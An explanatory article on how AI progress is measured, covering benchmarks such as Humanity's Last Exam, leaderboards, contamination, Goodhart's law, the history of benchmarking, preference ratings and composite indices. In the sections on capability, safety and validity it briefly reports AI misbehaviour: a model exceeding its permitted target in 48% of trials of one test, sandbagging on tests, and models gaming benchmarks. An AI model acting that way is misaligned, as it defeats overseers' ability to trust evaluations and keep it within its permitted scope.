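# How Progress in AI Research Is Measured and Which Metrics Steer the Field

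## What is measured when AI progress is measured

Researchers, companies and governments judge progress in artificial intelligence (AI) largely by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Scores influence which problems researchers take up and how companies advertise new models. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 critical studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act.

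One such benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 academic questions that the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected from nearly 1,000 experts. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best system tested on the full set, OpenAI's o1, answered 8.0% of the questions correctly. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026, lists a score of 74.2% with tools, meaning that the model could, for example, search the web and run code while working on an answer.

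The scores in between come mostly from the *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, where the video-conferencing company Zoom lists developers' own results.

| Date | System | HLE score | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | No |
| February 2025 | Deep Research (OpenAI) | 26.6% | Yes |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy (xAI) | 44.4% | Yes |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 50.0% | Yes |
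| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 64.7% | Yes |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 74.2% | Yes |

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. A system from Zoom did so on 29 December, using tools.

Better models account for most of the rise in scores since January 2025, and allowing tools accounts for a smaller share. An online summary of Anthropic's tests, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives Claude Mythos Preview 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the official leaderboard, covers models without tools and has a top score of 54.80%.

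The starting scores were also low by design. Contributors had to submit questions that several leading models got wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, on which the models did worse on average than random guessing. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed this filter and went on to human reviewers. The models available when such an exam is built will score near zero on it, whatever else they can do, and Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

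The HLE score of 74.2% means that the model gave the accepted answer to about three in four difficult questions with short, known answers (a few of which are wrong). The score does not measure cost or time. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page by an independent testing company, reports that the model costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task on the company's own collection of tests at its highest effort setting. The HLE score also does not show whether the model stays within its instructions or whether the people who use it are better off.

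### The parts of a benchmark

Eriksson and colleagues break a benchmark down into a task, a test dataset and a metric. The task defines in general terms what kind of output should be produced from what kind of input. In HLE, the task is to answer a closed-ended academic question. The dataset pairs specific inputs with reference answers. For example, one HLE question is how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone near a hummingbird's tail, and the reference answer is a single number. About 14% of the questions include an image, and 24% are multiple choice.

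The metric turns a model's outputs into a number. HLE's main metric is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, acts as the judge. It extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference, accepting equivalent forms such as a decimal in place of a fraction. Scale Labs acknowledges that a different judge model or different instructions to the judge could change the results slightly in borderline cases.

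The choice of metric can change which model ranks first. HLE also asks each model to state its confidence in every answer, from 0% to 100%, and uses this to compute a calibration error. Answers are grouped by stated confidence, and the error is the root mean square of the gaps between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group. A model that is right half the time when it states 50% confidence has no error at that level. On the official leaderboard, the model with 54.80% accuracy has a calibration error of 39, while the runner-up, with 46.50% accuracy, has an error of 20, so ranking by calibration would reverse their order.

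A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their score on a benchmark, or on an index that combines several. The simplest leaderboards sort systems by score alone, but small differences may be due to chance, so Scale Labs puts a 95% confidence interval around each score. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If a model answers 55% of 2,500 questions correctly, the margin is about two percentage points either way. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose lower bound is above its own upper bound. By this rule, five models with scores from 44.32% to 46.50% share second place.

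"State of the art" means the best score yet reported on a benchmark, but that score can be hard to identify. Zoom created its leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) because people kept getting the record wrong. The official ranking leaves out systems that use tools, and many reports mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only portion, which is generally easier. Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4% on the full exam and 50.7% on the text-only questions, so comparing its text-only score with an equally good system's full-exam score could make it appear about six points better.

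The software around the model also affects the score, sometimes more than the model does. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 62.7% with the standard test software of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own system. OpenAI's announcement featured the higher score. A state-of-the-art claim is unclear unless it specifies the questions, tools and software used.

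### Capability, safety and relationships

HLE belongs to the largest family of measures, which test capability, and the hummingbird question is a small example of such a test. Capability is what a system can do at its best, such as solving a problem or finishing a task. Two other families measure how systems behave and what they do for people.

Safety measures are tests or records meant to show how likely a system is to cause harm, whether through accident, misuse or its own conduct. Alignment measures assess the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

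Relational quality is how good a person's ongoing interactions with an AI system are for that person, including trust, dependence and effects on their relationships with other people. Researchers could observe, for example, whether someone who confides in a chatbot every evening sees friends more or less often six months later. Developers do run some related tests, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes user wellbeing among its standard safety evaluations. But these evaluations test how the model handles requests, and a user can get a good reply to one message and still develop a harmful habit over a year.

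The OpenAI test also differs from an exam question in that it measures propensity, which is what a system tends to do when it has several options. GPT-5.6 Sol was able to stay within its target, and did so about half the time. Safety testers need to know about both capability and propensity. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1's underlying model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. This is a finding about capability, and greater capability here is more concerning. How often the model would give such help depends on its propensities and the safeguards around it.

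Capability and propensity also call for different amounts of evidence. One correct solution to a hard problem is strong evidence that a system can solve it, provided that the system neither guessed nor remembered the answer. A propensity is a rate, so testers have to estimate it from many trials in varied situations. If a system misbehaves in none of *n* independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, so after a hundred clean trials the system could still misbehave about 3% of the time. This estimate also assumes that the system behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Failure on a capability test is harder to interpret than success for a similar reason, since a model may underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues cite work in which researchers made models do this.

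Reliability falls somewhere between the two. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when the measure required consistent success across repeated attempts and closely related questions. Some of that fall is arithmetic, since four independent attempts at 97% each will all succeed only about 89% of the time. The lower figure is more useful to someone who gives a model a long series of small jobs.

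Humanity's Last Exam was designed for automatic scoring. It requires short answers that experts accept as correct and prohibits open-ended questions and matters of subjective interpretation, so a computer can mark thousands of replies at little cost. A person's relationship with a chatbot has no reference answer to mark against. The same level of reliance may help one person through an illness and isolate another, and the effects can take months to appear. User ratings do not settle the matter, because a person who has come to depend on a chatbot may rate it very highly. A researcher would also need to know how that person would have fared without it.

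### Validity, saturation, contamination and Goodhart's law

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. HLE plausibly measures expert knowledge and reasoning on closed questions. Phan and colleagues reject treating it as a measure of the ability to do science, writing that high accuracy "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". Evidence for that ability has to come from research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) supplies some, reporting that the models solved two open problems in black hole physics.

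Validity is especially hard to establish for a test of intelligence in general. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, cites a collection of some 70 definitions of intelligence and argues that, without a clear concept, evaluations tend to fragment across tasks and research programmes. Two people can then agree on every score and still disagree about how intelligent a system is, because one means learning and the other means efficiency.

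A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are so close together that it no longer separates the best systems. OpenAI describes FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as saturated after GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, which leaves a better model at most two points to gain. HLE is not yet saturated, since Anthropic's own table has Claude Fable 5.2 at 74.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%. Its practical limit is below 100%, however, because a correct answer loses marks wherever the reference answer is wrong. Scale Labs calls this limit the "noise ceiling". The Center for AI Safety publishes a revised version of the exam, HLE-Rolling, for researchers to switch to once models reach that limit.

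Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. A model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. This is hard to rule out for HLE because its questions are public. A model with web search can also find answers in online copies of the exam or articles about it. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked known sources of answers, had another model check the transcripts for signs of looked-up answers, and counted confirmed cases as wrong. Other developers filter less or do not describe their filtering, so scores with tools are not all equally trustworthy.

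Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less informative once people aim at it. A school that wants better exam results can drill its pupils on past papers, and the results then become a worse guide to what the pupils know. *What are AI Benchmarks?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, similarly warns that models may "game" a test. Developers are under considerable pressure to raise scores. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on ARC-AGI, an earlier version of the puzzle benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra later received its two scores. Goodhart's law is distinct from contamination, which can happen by accident. It applies even to a perfectly secret test if developers keep whatever changes raise the score.

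### Ranking, tracking and training

How much these problems matter depends on what a score is for. Someone choosing between current models needs a ranking, which requires testing the models on the same questions under the same conditions. The questions can be new, and they should be hard enough to separate the leading models. A ranking on one test may not hold on another. In Anthropic's table, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 49.1% to 41.1% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, but trails it by 51.4% to 53.9% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows.

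Tracking a field over several years requires the questions and conditions to stay the same, but keeping a ranking useful often requires changing them. The September 2026 version of HLE-Rolling replaces some easy questions with harder ones, so its scores cannot continue a series that starts with o1's 8.0%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original HLE as a legacy evaluation and uses a refined version, HLE-Diamond, in the company's index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places Claude Fable 5.2 first on HLE-Diamond and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. HLE-Diamond is a sound way to compare current models, but its scores start a new series.

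A measure can also be a target for training. Developers may reward a model directly for a high score, or try many designs and keep those that score best. Models now do some of this work themselves. Anthropic advertises that Claude Fable 5.2 "hill-climbs machine learning metrics", meaning that it improves a system step by step according to a score. A training target has to take little compute to calculate and remain a good guide while a powerful optimiser searches for ways to raise it. Few exams remain good guides under that pressure, and a benchmark that developers have trained towards is a poor basis for ranking models or tracking progress. HLE has a private set of questions for this reason. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably been fitted to the public exam. Scale Labs do not publish scores on the private set, so outsiders cannot make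 that comparison.

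## How benchmark scores became the field's test of progress

Benchmark scores have been the standard evidence of progress in AI since the late 1980s. In the three decades before that, researchers relied on argument, reputation and demonstrations. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* by Koch and Peterson (2024) is a sociological history of this change from 1956 to 2021. Koch and Peterson searched archives, traced the popularity of different methods across 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018, and interviewed 45 researchers, officials and executives. Some of the interviewees had introduced scored contests at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military body that funded much of early AI research.

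This kind of evidence shows what people intended better than it shows causes. Knowing how events turned out affects how people remember them. Many of the field's founders had also died, so Koch and Peterson interviewed researchers who had trained in the founders' groups. Counts of papers can show when research shifted but not why, because faster computers, larger datasets and corporate money arrived in the same years. There is also no second field of AI that developed without benchmarks to use as a comparison.

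### Funding people instead of projects

The founders of AI disagreed about what they were trying to build. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wanted programs that solved problems the way people do, John McCarthy wanted formal logic, and Frank Rosenblatt wanted networks of artificial neurons. Each camp had successes on toy problems, such as small puzzles or moving virtual blocks, but they rarely carried over to larger problems, where the number of possibilities grows exponentially.

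DARPA's money allowed each camp to pursue its own approach. Licklider, who directed the agency's early computing work from 1962 to 1964, believed in funding "people, not projects". MIT received $2.2 million in 1963, and leading researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT received grants of $2 million to $3 million a year for decades, with few conditions. Programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they watched speakers for signs of nervousness and took cues from the other grant holders in the room.

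Most sciences do without official scores because they have what Koch and Peterson call organic evaluation. Reviewers examine a paper before publication, and over the following years other researchers adopt, cite or ignore its ideas. Both groups weigh many qualities at once, including accuracy, novelty, simplicity and cost. In formal evaluation, a central body chooses one or a few measures in advance and everyone gets a quick, clear result, as in a clinical trial. Early AI had peer review, but its camps shared no standard for a good theory, so organic evaluation produced little agreement.

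The problem with this became clear with expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules to facts that specialists had entered by hand. They worked well on narrow jobs such as reading mass spectrometry reports, and investors funded more ambitious versions for tasks like medical diagnosis. But the programs failed wherever nobody had entered the relevant fact. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because its builders had not encoded the link between such diseases and sex. In the late 1980s many AI start-ups closed, and the unconditional grants disappeared.

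Speech recognition had its own crisis much earlier. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at the telephone research centre Bell Labs, published a letter comparing the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He wrote that the field's promoters used deceit and glamour "to sell suckers". The letter largely ended interest in funding computational linguistics until 1986, apart from one last attempt between 1972 and 1975.

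### The common task framework

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a way to show funders what they were getting for their money. Research teams would compete to transcribe recordings that their systems had never processed. The team that transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Having rivals compete on one dataset with one metric became known as the common task framework. Pierce's attack and the shortage of money for speech research probably explain the proposal better than the slump in expert systems does, because the worst of the slump came later. The slump helps to explain why researchers accepted the proposal.

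Charles Wayne, a DARPA manager who had come from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon entered a rule-based system, and BBN Technologies entered a statistical one called a hidden Markov model. This kind of model treats speech as a series of unobserved states, such as the sounds that make up a word. It estimates from recorded examples how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given signal, then finds the words that best account for a new recording. The statistical model won narrowly in 1987 and decisively the following year, when Wayne invited five more teams.

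The second win makes it unlikely that the first was luck. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". The two contests did more to settle that dispute than years of argument, although their crude metric gave a trivial word the same weight as one that changed the meaning of a sentence. The contests do not show that benchmarking made statistical methods strong. Koch and Peterson attribute the earlier contempt largely to weak computers and scarce data, and by 1987 computing power and the supply of data had both grown.

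Shared test data was also an older idea. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a genealogy of benchmarking, begins with Highleyman, a Bell Labs researcher who worked with a colleague to collect 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people. In 1963 he offered to mail copies to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping. One published character recognition method with a reported accuracy of 78.4% scored only 19.6% on Highleyman's data. One of the method's inventors then trained it on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other ten. This was probably the first documented case of separate training and test data.

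Highleyman called his dataset an incomplete and temporary standard. DARPA added money and a neutral evaluator, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which created and distributed the test data. Some researchers complained that the testing was like "being in first grade again". But laboratories began testing their own systems every hour, and some joined the contests without DARPA funding, which suggests that researchers found the scores useful for their own work.

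Histories of the period differ on who introduced the framework and on the order of events. Orr and Kang credit Wayne and do not mention Sears. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) presents the 1987 result as one of the causes of the slump in AI funding, while Koch and Peterson present the contest as a response to the slump. The timing of Sears's proposal favours Koch and Peterson, since he wanted a contest because funders already distrusted the field.

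### From government contests to company laboratories

Scored contests soon spread to information retrieval and computer vision. In 1993 researchers at Bell Labs introduced MNIST, a set of handwritten digits adapted from NIST data, as a shared benchmark for vision research. Academic conferences began to run their own competitions, such as the KDD Cup, and companies began to sponsor them. The main machine-learning venues eventually expected a state-of-the-art score from the papers they accepted.

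The Netflix Prize brought such contests to a much wider public. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered $1 million for a system that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. According to Orr and Kang, the company released 100 million ratings, held back a private test set and ran a public leaderboard. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part. A team led by AT&T researchers reached the target in June 2009 by combining 104 algorithms.

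Netflix never used the winning system, because the gain in accuracy did not justify the engineering work. The leaderboard accurately measured progress in predicting customers' ratings, but those predictions also mattered less to Netflix after it started streaming films in 2007 and could record what customers watched.

ImageNet had a greater effect on research. In its annual challenge, systems sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet beat the competing systems by about 11 percentage points (Freiesleben and Zezulka, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2025). The best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

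AlexNet's design was close to that of LeNet, a 1989 network. The main change was that its authors trained it on graphics cards, which let them increase the number of parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) from about 10,000 to 60 million. ImageNet also supplied far more labelled images than any earlier academic dataset. Like the 1987 speech contest, the 2012 challenge revealed an advantage that better hardware and more data had made possible.

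Large technology companies had the most data and computing power, and they soon employed the researchers too. Google founded its Google Brain laboratory in 2011 and bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, while Facebook opened its own laboratory in 2013. According to Koch and Peterson, the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. A former research director at the Chinese company Baidu told them that "NIST no longer matters". DARPA chose the tasks in the 1980s, but by 2021 researchers at companies and elite universities were producing most of the widely used benchmarks.

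### The monoculture thesis

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking helped turn AI research into an "epistemic monoculture", a field that pursues a single approach, ever-larger neural networks, and judges it by a single value, predictive accuracy. If researchers need a record score to publish, their safest course is to slightly improve the current best system. Companies have a similar reason for caution, since adding data and computing power brings fairly dependable gains and a new idea may bring none.

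A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, argues that benchmarking and neural networks strengthened each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which is what large networks are best at. The networks are also hard to interpret, so researchers have few other ways to judge them.

Koch and Peterson found that benchmark tables, which report accuracy after training on the full dataset, had largely replaced learning curves in machine-learning papers. A learning curve plots a method's accuracy against the number of examples used to train it. Suppose one method is 80% accurate after a thousand examples and 85% accurate after a million, while another goes from 60% to 92%. The first would suit a hospital with few records of a rare disease, and the second would suit a company with millions of photographs. A benchmark table would report only the 85% and 92%, leaving out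 the first method's advantage on the smaller dataset. The shift to such tables removed one incentive to design methods that learn from little data.

Other values also became less influential. Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning required algorithms to be accurate while limiting their use of data and computing time, and Vladimir Vapnik's statistical learning theory favoured simple models. The families of methods that competed in the 1990s and 2000s included decision trees, whose steps a person can follow, and support vector machines, which come with mathematical guarantees. Research on neural networks began growing rapidly in 2013, while the number of papers on the other families stayed roughly level, so their share of a fast-growing field shrank.

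These counts fit the monoculture thesis, but they would look much the same if neural networks had been the better method. Benchmarking also cannot be the whole cause, because several approaches flourished under it for about 25 years. Neural networks were out of favour in the early 2000s and returned to favour because of their results on a benchmark. Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks created the conditions for the narrowing, and that hardware, data and corporate resources then made it last. They think it is impossible to say whether a monoculture produces better or worse science, and they grant that this one has moved AI closer to its original goal of general intelligence.

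Some researchers in the field had similar worries. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht used an award speech to compare deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to alchemy. Yann LeCun, the designer of LeNet, replied that rejecting working methods because theory could not yet explain them was like looking for lost keys only under the street light. Recht later tested whether benchmark scores could be trusted.

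### Hardt's defence and the re-created test sets

The best-known defence of benchmarks comes from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he lists the usual complaints, including that benchmarks narrow research, encourage gaming and favour large companies, and writes that "all of this is true". But he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because they broke the rules of statistics and still drove progress.

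Researchers are supposed to keep the test set unseen while they build their models, but machine-learning researchers put test sets online and tried model after model on them. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 models on 10,000 images, and every model has a true accuracy of 75%. If their errors are independent, the best model will score about 76.4% by luck alone, and a laboratory that reports this score will be claiming progress it has not made. After years of choosing models this way, a leaderboard could reflect luck and fitting to the test more than the quality of the models.

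In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for this by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny images. They took images from the original sources and followed the original procedures, down to the instructions for the workers who checked the labels. They then tested existing models on 10,000 new ImageNet images and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking hardly changed. The table shows some of the ImageNet results.

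| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

A straight line fits the ImageNet results well: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points. By this formula, a model that scored 80% on the old test would score 68.6% on the new one, and a model that scored 70% would score 57.5%. A ten-point lead on the old test became about eleven points on the new one. The slope for CIFAR-10 was steeper, at 1.69.

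The drop in accuracy could have come from chance, from fitting to the old test set or from a difference in difficulty between the old and new images. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for only about one point either way, which is too little to explain the drop. If fitting were the main cause, the later models should have lost the most, because they came after more years of tuning on the same test, but they lost slightly less than the earlier ones. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that fitting had lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount, but a uniform loss would not affect the ranking.

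The researchers had better evidence for a difference in difficulty. At least ten workers had judged whether each candidate image belonged to its category, so the researchers could build versions of the test with more or less agreement among the workers. On the version with the images that the most workers had selected, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test. On the version that matched the original most closely in agreement, they scored about 12 points lower. Both versions had correct labels and used images from the same website, yet the choice of which images to include moved scores by about 14 points, roughly the range that separated all the neural networks after AlexNet.

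In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) went further and built a dataset meant to differ from ImageNet in almost everything but size. They chose 1,000 unrelated categories and selected web images by their captions, with no human checking. They trained six well-known network designs on it from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each. The best accuracy was about 50%, compared with about 85% on ImageNet. But the six designs ranked in the same order on both datasets, and the relative gains from one design to the next were similar. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that a very different dataset could have led researchers to the same improvements.

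Hardt infers that the main scientific product of benchmarks is rankings rather than scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka agree that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not about how accurate they are in general. But rankings are reliable only when the gaps are large. On the new ImageNet test, the original leader came third and the model originally in fourth place came first, though their accuracies were the same to one decimal place. About a fifth of ImageNet pictures have more than one plausible label, and the gaps between models shrank when experts allowed several correct labels per image. Beating the record by half a point is therefore much weaker evidence of progress than AlexNet's 11-point lead.

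Stable rankings also have no bearing on most of the monoculture thesis. All six designs in the ImageNot study were neural networks that had already succeeded on ImageNet. Their stable order is good evidence that researchers chose well among the systems they had, but we can't infer from it what they would have built if conferences had rewarded learning from little data as much as accuracy.

### Models trained on different data

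The studies of ImageNet compared models that had mostly learned from the same training images, so a higher score usually meant a better method. Language model developers, by contrast, use different collections of training text, which they often keep private. One model may have been trained on thousands of problems like those on the test, and another on very few. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from contamination because the training data need not include the test questions, and they do not regard it as malpractice. But it distorts comparisons between models, much as a preparation course distorts exam results when only some students take it.

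Rankings of language models are much less stable. Zhang (2026) reports a comparison of 61 models on 24 benchmarks, which measured agreement between benchmarks using Kendall's τ. This is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked roughly one pair in four in opposite orders.

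The full study, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), proposes giving every model the same extra training on material for a benchmark before the test, so that all of them are equally prepared. Different benchmarks then rank the models much more similarly. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result without a separate training set. Each model trains on one example from the benchmark and then practises on the remaining questions using reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that earn a reward. After this training, two sets of mathematics problems that had ranked the models differently gave similar rankings.

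Hardt's argument therefore still holds for language models, but only after an adjustment that ordinary leaderboards do not make. The adjusted ranking shows which model has the most potential after equal preparation, which is useful to a researcher comparing training methods or a company that plans to train a model further. Someone who will use a model as it comes may care more about the unadjusted score, since practice on similar tasks helps if those are the tasks they need done.

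Hardt also sees problems with language-model benchmarks that extra training does not solve. Many rankings now combine results from a wide range of tasks, and in some of them adding a weak model can change the order of the leaders. Models are also becoming as capable as the people and programs that grade them. Statistical methods can correct for an AI judge's bias using a small number of human answers. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human answers would.

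## How the leading capability measures are calculated

Single benchmarks like HLE stop distinguishing between the best models within a few years, and most leaderboards cover only current models. The most cited capability measures in 2026 are meant to avoid these problems. Arena ranks models by users' votes, and composite indices combine results from many benchmarks. The time horizon, from the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), measures ability by how long humans take to do the tasks a model can complete. Two other measures track how well a model predicts text and how much it costs to reach a given score.

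### Preference ratings

On the website Arena, a user types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking competitors from pairwise results. On the usual 400-point scale, borrowed from chess, and leaving ties aside:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

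A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of comparisons between them, rising to 76% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead.

The formula assumes that a single number captures each model's strength. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, A should beat C in 76%. But suppose A also beats C in only 64%, perhaps because C writes better prose and many voters who compared those two wanted prose. No set of ratings fits all three results. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the best-fitting ratings place A about 67 points above B and B about 67 points above C. They predict that A beats B in 60% of votes, B beats C in 60%, and A beats C in 68%.

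The gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other in a vote. A single rating has no meaning on its own, since adding 100 points to every model would change no prediction. A model rated 100 points above last year's leader is expected to win 64% of votes against it, whether both give poor answers or excellent ones. Comparisons across years also depend on older models staying in the pool and on users' requests staying similar, although people tend to ask for harder things as models improve. Voters may prefer a long, neatly formatted answer to a correct one, and companies can raise their ratings by testing several private versions and publishing only the best.

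### Composite indices

The simplest composite index is a weighted average, like Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The company multiplies a model's score on each benchmark by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The choice of weights can decide which model comes first. Take the two benchmarks on which Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon split the lead in Anthropic's table:

| Weight of FrontierCode 2.0 | Weight of AutomationBench | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
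|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50.3 | 47.5 |
| 20% | 80% | 50.9 | 51.3 |

Gemini leads whenever the coding benchmark gets less than about 24% of the weight. A software company and a firm that automates paperwork would have good reasons to choose different weights.

A test's influence on the ranking depends on how widely its scores vary, as well as on its stated weight. If models range from 20% to 80% on one test and from 90% to 95% on another, the first test will largely determine the ranking even when both have equal weight. A weighted average also needs a score for every model on every test, and changing the tests starts a new series.

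The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, avoids this by estimating the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. It uses 41 benchmarks, and a model does not have to take them all. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI gives the formula as:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

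A model whose ECI equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply the score rises around that point. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08, respectively. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

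Overlapping results make it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both, scoring 82% on the easy one and 18% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the third model's scores put the benchmarks' difficulties about 30 points apart, which is enough to place the old and new models on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, uses the resulting series to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations.

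The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no natural unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two choices set the scale for all other scores. A model at 150 is therefore not 15% more capable than one at 130. The spacing between scores also depends on the logistic formula, so a claim that progress is steady in ECI points depends partly on the choice of formula.

In Epoch AI's table of record scores, OpenAI's o3 has 147.06 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro has 158.55 in March 2026, a pace of about 13 points a year. Single steps are less certain than the trend. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.07, with a 90% interval from 153.04 to 157.24. GPT-5.3 Codex followed within two months at 156.22, with an interval from 153.70 to 159.65. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real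 work?*

The index depends on the assumption that one general ability explains most of the differences in scores. A model that is excellent at coding but poor at reading images gets a middling score that reflects neither skill. The index also depends on which benchmarks are available. Test makers often select questions that current models fail, as in HLE, so a benchmark's estimated difficulty partly reflects the weaknesses of the models available when it was built.

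### METR's time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon has a natural unit, human working time. It is the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as possible, then takes the geometric mean of their successful times. This gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates.

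Each model tries each task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on short tasks to near 0% on long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length)))

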